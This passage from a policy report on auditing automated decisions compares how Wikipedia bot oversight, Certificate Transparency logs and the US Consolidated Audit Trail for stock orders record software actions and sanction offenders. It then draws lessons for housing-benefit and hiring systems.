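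| Correct the housing office's threshold | 16 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 20 |

The two changes remove a total of 16 refusals when each is made alone, but 20 when both are made, because the score and the threshold made each other's effects worse. One way to divide the 20 is to average each change's effect over both possible orders. Replacing the score removes 12 refusals if done first and 16 if done second, an average of 14. Correcting the threshold removes 4 or 8, an average of 6. This method, the Shapley value from game theory, gives shares that add up to the total, so it suits dividing compensation better than Chockler and Halpern's degrees. It doesn't establish whether either organisation breached a duty.

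Attribution may also be more reliable across many cases than in a single case. In logs from one hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, although they often misattributed individual failures. A regulator could use such a result to decide which supplier to inspect, but it would be weak evidence against a supplier in a particular tenant's case.

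Discrimination can also build up along the chain even if each organisation's own figures look acceptable. If applicants must pass three successive checks by different organisations, and women pass each one at 90% of the rate for men, women's overall pass rate is 0.9³, or about 73%, of men's. That is below the four-fifths level that US agencies use as a warning sign, although each check alone is well above it. None of the three organisations would discover this from its own figures, so someone needs to be given the duty in advance of collecting the results and calculating the rate for the whole chain.

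## Three systems in use: Wikipedia bots, web certificates and stock orders

Three existing arrangements combine records of automated decisions from many people or organisations and act on them. Volunteers supervise the programs that edit Wikipedia. Browser makers supervise the companies that vouch for the identity of websites. American regulators trace stock orders, many of them placed by software, from one firm to the next.

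### Programs that edit Wikipedia

Editors have used programs called bots on Wikipedia since 2002. Most bots do routine tasks such as correcting misspellings, but a few evaluate people's edits. On the English-language edition, ClueBot NG scores new edits with machine learning and undoes those it classifies as vandalism, usually within seconds. It sometimes undoes an honest edit, and the contributor can then report the mistake or restore the text.

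Someone who wants to run a bot on English Wikipedia describes the task on a public page. The Bot Approvals Group, a team of experienced volunteers, questions the operator and usually allows a short trial, often of about 50 edits, which anyone can inspect before the group decides. An approved bot has its own account, but its operator is responsible for everything it does. The account gets a "bot flag" that lets editors hide the bot's routine edits from the list of recent changes.

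Other language editions make their own rules. By 2013 a bot called Lsjbot had created a million very short articles across several of them.

Every Wikipedia article has a public history that shows each edit, the account that made it, the time, and usually a short summary of the reason. Anyone can compare two versions and restore the earlier one with a click, without asking permission. Editors call this a revert, and most mistakes lead to no further action.

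If a bot keeps making mistakes, editors complain to its operator, and an administrator can block its account. The block stops the damage at once and does not imply that the operator did anything wrong, so it works like the power to suspend a benefit program before anyone proves a violation. The approvals group can then withdraw its approval, and the bot loses its flag. The last sanctions apply to the operator personally. In 2012 the Arbitration Committee, a panel that editors elect, barred one of the site's most prolific bot operators from using any automation. The ban would also have covered a new bot under another name.

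Volunteers do most of this work, and there are fewer of them than there used to be. English Wikipedia has about 800 administrators, down from about 1,000 in 2006. Editors often appointed 40 to 50 new administrators a month in 2005 and 2006, but only nine in total in the first half of 2012.

### Bots that seemed to fight

Counting the entries in a public record can be misleading, even when the record is complete. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits. Over ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other people about three times each. Newspapers wrote about secret wars between bots that had lasted for years.

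In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2018) repeated the analysis and read the edits in context. They concluded that the vast majority of the supposed fights were routine and often cooperative work.

The mistake can arise with redirects, which are pages that send readers on to another page. Suppose an editor renames the article "Maize" to "Corn", and a bot updates the redirect "Indian corn" to point to the new name. A year later, editors reverse the renaming, and a second bot points the redirect to "Maize" again. The second bot's edit counts as a revert because it restores an earlier version of the page. But both bots worked correctly, and the disagreement was between editors over the article's title.

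The researchers could correct the earlier conclusion because bots usually record what they are doing in the edit summary. They used patterns in those summaries to sort the reverts by type. If the housing vendor's program kept overwriting the data supplier's corrections, an investigator would also have to determine whether this was conflict or routine, and a log of times and amounts would not be enough without the reasons for each change.

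Wikipedia also relies on bots for much of its monitoring. ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker found that people and other tools eventually undid the damage the bot would have caught, but reverting took almost twice as long. Monitoring did not collapse because these people and tools overlapped with the bot, though readers saw more vandalism in the meantime.

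### AI-written text and the limits of page histories

Wikipedia has tightened its rules on AI since 2025. In August 2025, the English edition began letting editors nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. The text must contain visible evidence, such as references to books that don't exist or a sentence in which a chatbot addresses its user. In March 2026, editors prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, except for copy-editing one's own writing and machine translation from another language edition.

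An AI agent that edits without a person approving each change also falls under the older bot policy, so its operator needs permission first. But the page history shows which account made an edit, not what software the person used, so someone who pastes in fluent machine-written paragraphs with genuine references may go undetected. A citation to a book that doesn't exist is much easier to detect, because any reader can look for the book.

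The Wikipedia community can be lenient with bots because an editor can restore a damaged page in seconds. The harm is harder to undo when a tenant loses her home after a wrong benefit decision, so Wikipedia is a better model for record-keeping than for the pace of sanctions.

### Public lists of web certificates

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks for evidence that the site belongs to the bank in the form of a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, mostly through software. A program checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to place a particular file on the site, and then signs the certificate.

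Each browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts, and usually any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any domain. One careless authority therefore endangers every website, including those that use a different authority. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued a certificate for Google's domains, which someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Google had never requested the certificate and had no list of issued certificates to check. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company soon went bankrupt.

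Google engineers then proposed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each certificate to several logs, which use Merkle trees so that outsiders can check that no entry has disappeared. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to listing the certificate, typically within 24 hours. Chrome has rejected new certificates without these timestamps since April 2018, and Apple introduced a similar requirement later that year. If an authority keeps a certificate out of the logs, many visitors' browsers will therefore reject it.

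The logs let a domain's owner, the one party that knows whether a certificate was authorized, find false ones by searching for its own name or subscribing to alerts. They do not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate. An owner who never checks gets little protection, although independent researchers also search for suspicious entries.

Outsiders can check the logs too. In 2021, a wrong bit in a log run by DigiCert, an American certificate authority, made the log's entries inconsistent with the tree head it had signed. An outside monitor noticed, and the log stopped accepting certificates without anyone first having to decide whether the fault was an accident or an attack.

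### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

The longest well-documented use of this evidence was against Symantec, an American security company whose certificates were more than 30% of those in use in 2015. The table lists the events in the case from the first finding to the last sanction.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2015 | Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had not requested. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates, then 164 more for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered | Symantec dismissed staff. Google required it to log all certificates from June 2016 and to undergo an outside audit |
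| January 2017 | Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more than 100 improper certificates in the logs | Symantec investigated and ended the programme under which partner companies checked applicants |
| March 2017 | Symantec's answers led Google to question at least 30,000 certificates from four partners | Google proposed to withdraw trust gradually |
| September 2017 | Months of public discussion about Symantec's supervision of its partners | Google published a final timetable |
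| April 2018 | No new finding needed | Chrome 66 rejected Symantec certificates from before June 2016 |
| October 2018 | No new finding needed | Chrome 70 rejected nearly all the others from Symantec's old systems |

Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and said that only 127 certificates were improper. That figure counts the certificates Symantec had identified as wrong, while Google's figure of 30,000 counts those whose issue nobody could properly vouch for. Google considered this enough to act on, since browsers accept certificates only because the checks behind them are reliable, but a fine for 30,000 violations would have needed better proof.

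The investigations in 2015 and 2017 both began with the public logs, but the logs could not show how Symantec supervised its partners. That information emerged from questions on a public mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and from Symantec's written answers. Annual audits had not prevented the problem.

The full sanction took effect just over three years after the first finding. Rejecting all of Symantec's certificates at once would have produced security warnings on a large share of the web, and most of the affected site owners had done nothing wrong. The delay gave them time to buy replacements. Even with its huge number of customers, Symantec could not wait for the browsers to give in, and it meanwhile sold the business to DigiCert.

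In 2024, Google used a less disruptive method against Entrust, another large authority. After a series of compliance failures, Chrome stopped accepting Entrust certificates whose earliest log timestamp fell after a cut-off in November. Older certificates worked until they expired, so the sanction punished Entrust through lost sales while sparing its existing customers. This was possible only because the logs contained dates that Entrust could not change.

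### The power of a few browser makers

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla maintain the most important lists of accepted certificate authorities. An authority removed from Chrome's list can hardly sell certificates, because website owners want certificates that work for every visitor. The sanction is strong and comparatively quick because the browser makers don't need to collect a fine or prove a case in court.

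It also makes the browser makers' own conduct hard to control. Google produces the most widely used browser, operates logs and owns a certificate authority, so it judges companies with which it competes. The public mailing lists oblige browser makers to explain themselves to some extent. Mozilla and others can reach a different decision, but power is very unequal among these centres of authority. A certificate authority that considers a removal unfair has no independent body to appeal to and can only argue in public or sue.

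### Following a stock order from firm to firm

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group for stricter financial regulation, nearly $1 trillion of stock-market value temporarily disappeared. Some shares sank to a dollar while others rose above $100,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, took months to work out what had happened.

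The information existed, but at different firms and in different formats. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older systems. One recorded only completed trades, so it omitted orders that traders changed or cancelled. Another, run by the industry body FINRA, received orders from brokers but not directly from the exchanges. Records could be joined reliably only if they shared what the SEC calls "key fields", such as a common order number, and some had none.

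In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database of orders in American shares and share options. They reported it complete in July 2024. It links an order's steps by what the SEC calls a "daisy chain approach", which this invented example shows:

1. A customer sends an order to a broker, which numbers it A17 and reports its arrival.
2. The broker routes A17 to a trading firm, which numbers it B52. Both report the transfer.
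3. The trading firm sends B52 to an exchange, which numbers it X8 and reports that half of it has found a buyer.
4. The trading firm cancels the rest, and the cancellation enters the record too.
5. The database joins A17, B52 and X8 and gives the whole sequence a single identifier.

The sender and the recipient both report a transfer, so a missing or inconsistent report from one of them stands out. The housing-benefit scheme has no such double reporting. Its four organisations could add such an order number without showing one another the contents of their files. Unlike a hash, however, an ordinary order number can't be used to tell whether someone later altered the entry.

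Investigators use timestamps to put the separate orders in sequence. Brokers must keep most of their trading clocks within 50 milliseconds of a national standard, and exchanges must keep theirs within a much tighter limit. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so if programs at different brokers send orders 60 milliseconds apart, the timestamps alone can't prove which program acted first. Sixty milliseconds is a long time for trading software, so an investigator would also use the exchange's record of when each order arrived.

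The database received 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. The exchanges and FINRA own the system through CAT LLC, whose *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) gives error rates for June 2026 of 0.1789% for shares and 0.2010% for options. These rates are low, but the more records an order has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If errors were independent, about 1.8% of share orders with ten records would contain at least one.

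### What regulators have done with the record

The exchanges and FINRA search the data for signs of manipulation, and the SEC uses it in investigations. Better Markets describes three cases in which the SEC credited the CAT. In the largest, the SEC accused an asset manager's employee of tipping off an associate about the firm's coming trades, which produced at least $47 million in illegal profits. In another, two men allegedly made more than $2 million by trading on their employer's confidential information.

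The remaining case is the strongest argument for keeping a complete record of orders. The SEC charged a Florida man with spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that other traders react and move the price. He allegedly made more than $380,000 and sometimes spread his activity over accounts at several brokers. A list of completed trades would have left out the cancelled orders used in the deception, and any one broker would have seen only part of the activity. Investigators had other ways to trace the other two schemes, though perhaps slower ones.

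Brokers and traders who break the rules can face fines, the loss of their profits, suspension, and in serious cases a permanent bar from the industry. Trading software can do great damage before any of these penalties takes effect. In August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million fourteen months later. Since the 2010 crash, exchanges have also had to pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast, without waiting to find out whose program is responsible.

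The CAT's records would still not fully explain the 2010 crash that led to its creation. Investigators traced the start of the crash largely to a very big sale of stock-index futures in Chicago. Futures have a different regulator, and the CAT doesn't cover them. It also records what a program ordered but not why. To show that a trader never meant to complete an order, an investigator has to infer it from the pattern of orders and cancellations or obtain the firm's emails and code separately.

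### Who should pay for the audit trail

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the system would cost at most $65 million to build and $55 million a year to run. By the end of 2022 the exchanges and FINRA had spent $518 million on building it, about eight times the upper estimate. The first budget they approved for 2025 exceeded $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

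Much of the increase in costs, which SEC chairman Paul Atkins said had "ballooned beyond belief", reflects trading volume. The plan assumed 14.6 trillion records a year, which at the SEC's upper estimate of $55 million meant about $3.80 per million records. Dividing the 2025 budget by the number of events in 2024 gives about $1.60 per million. The system cost less per record than planned but several times more overall, because it had to handle more than ten times as much data. Part of the extra data came from options quotes, whose median number per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

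Better Markets replies that $248 million is tiny compared with the industry's pre-tax income of over $75 billion in 2024. This shows that the industry can afford the system, but the system could still not be worth its cost. Better Markets also compares the cost with losses from fraud. That comparison doesn't show the system is worth its cost either, because nobody has established how much fraud the CAT prevents or uncovers that other records would have missed.

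The way the exchanges and FINRA governed the system made costs harder to control. Each had one vote, and important decisions needed 19 of the 28 votes, according to FINRA (2026). Four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 votes, and as few as two groups could block a decision. FINRA had only one vote, although it oversees the more than 40% of share trading that takes place away from exchanges. Brokers had to supply data and pay fees but had no vote. FINRA has its own interest in the matter, since it shares the costs and its subsidiary operates the database, but the voting figures are not disputed. Eleven years after the first funding proposal, there was still no permanent funding arrangement.

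In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the CAT's cost for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. It also allowed the exchanges and FINRA to pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court cancelled that order on 25 July 2025. In *American Securities Association v. SEC* (2025), Judge Brasher wrote that the SEC had not explained why brokers could end up paying everything under a plan that required the exchanges and FINRA to contribute too, and that it had relied on its 2016 economic analysis after the real costs had turned out to be far higher. The court did not decide whether the CAT was lawful.

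The system kept running after the ruling. CAT LLC's *CAT Alert 2025-03* (2025) told brokers that the court had put its decision on hold to give the SEC time to respond, so the fees remained in force. The SEC approved a new funding order in March 2026. The American Securities Association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order* reports that, within days, the trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that order too.

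### Customer numbers without names

The original plan was to store customers' personal details next to their trades. Critics objected that this gave the government a file on investors who were not under suspicion and gave hackers a single place to find it. The SEC dropped Social Security numbers in 2020, then names, addresses and years of birth for American individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it approved removing the remaining customer details, including those already in the database.

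Each customer still has a coded number, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers. If they find something suspicious, they ask the broker for the name. The American Securities Association calls even this number "Orwellian". Better Markets argues instead that removing names slows investigations and does little for privacy, because banks and brokers still hold the same details. But they hold those details in many separate files, and a thief who broke into one central database could have obtained details from all of them.

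The coded number seems a reasonable compromise. Officials can still detect a scheme spread over several accounts, but they need an extra step to learn who someone is. The code is less effective if an offender uses other people's accounts, as the SEC said the Florida trader sometimes did. A benefits authority could adopt the same arrangement, with one body holding the coded decisions and another holding the key to the names.

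Better Markets complains that the SEC has let the system delete records after three years, while the time limit for bringing a securities-fraud case is generally five. Storage costs money, but the system should keep records at least until that time limit has passed.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose, and Congress would pay for the system, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The proposal would write the 50-millisecond limit into an SEC rule and require firms to check their clocks before the markets open and during the day, and to keep records of those checks for at least three years. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade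 Data* (2026).

The change would make the same body responsible for choosing what to collect and for covering the cost, which was never the case under the shared arrangement. FINRA and several large trading businesses had asked for public funding. The drawback is that a Congress that disliked market surveillance could cut the budget, and regulators no longer have all the older systems to fall back on, since FINRA closed its own order database in 2021.

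### What hiring and benefit systems lack

Wikipedia's editors, the browser makers and the stock-market regulators all know whom to hold responsible. Each bot has an account and an operator, each certificate carries its issuer's signature, and each order report identifies a firm. Real names aren't necessary, since editors can block an account without knowing who owns it. In hiring, there is no list of the systems in use, and New York City can't tell which employers use a tool that its law covers. The housing office, by contrast, has contracts with its supplier, vendor and appeals contractor, so it could start identifying all of them in every record immediately.

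Their events also have a standard form. An edit, a certificate and an order each have a clear beginning and a fixed set of details, so outsiders can search millions of them with one program. Job applications are less uniform. One employer's software rejects applicants below a certain score, while another's ranks them and leaves 300 on pages that no recruiter opens. The second employer may have no record marking any of those 300 as rejected. A useful standard would have to record each applicant's position in the list and whether anyone opened the file.

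Benefit decisions are much easier to standardise, because the office grants, changes or refuses a payment. A shared case number, the program version, the threshold and a link to the previous step would cover most of what an investigator needs. At four entries per decision, the 10,000 monthly decisions would produce 40,000 entries a month, while the CAT receives hundreds of billions in a day.

Finally, someone can exclude an offender in each of the three systems. Administrators block bots, browser makers reject an issuer's certificates, and regulators bar traders. New York's hiring law relies on fines and gives applicants no way to keep a bad tool out of the market. The housing office could drop its vendor, and a European authority could order a high-risk system withdrawn once the relevant duties apply. Nobody can exclude the housing office itself, because the tenants need it. An overseer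 would therefore need the power to withdraw the program and leave the office running by hand.

Two further differences make benefits and hiring harder to monitor. Anyone can help check Wikipedia's articles and websites' domain names because they are public, but tenants' incomes are private, so a benefits record would need restricted access like the CAT's. Errors are also harder to recognise. A company knows at once that it never requested a certificate, but a rejected applicant doesn't know how the others scored, and a tenant may not know what she was owed. A public list of decisions would help them much less than a public list of certificates helps a domain owner, unless someone with the original documents checked a sample of the decisions.

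| | Wikipedia bots | Web certificates | Stock orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software decides | Which edits to make or undo | Whether an applicant controls a domain | What to buy, sell or cancel, and where to send it |
| Who watches | Any reader or editor | Domain owners, researchers and browser makers | Exchanges, FINRA and the SEC |
| Sanctions, from mild to severe | Revert, complaint, block, loss of approval, ban on the operator | Questions in public, extra logging and audits, rejection of new certificates, rejection of all | Fine, loss of profits, suspension, permanent bar |
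| What the record shows | Account, time, exact change and usually a stated reason | Issuer, domain and date, in logs that outsiders can check for alterations | Each step of an order across firms, with a coded customer number |
| What it leaves out | The software a person used to write the text | How carefully the issuer checked the applicant | The reason for an order, and all futures trading |
| Who may read it | Everyone | Everyone | Regulators |
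| Cost | Mostly volunteers' time | Log operators and issuers pay | $518 million to build by the end of 2022, and a budget of about $156 million for 2026 |
| Main weakness | Too few administrators, and AI text that leaves no trace | A few browser makers decide, with no independent appeal | Fourteen years from crash to completion, and no settled funding |
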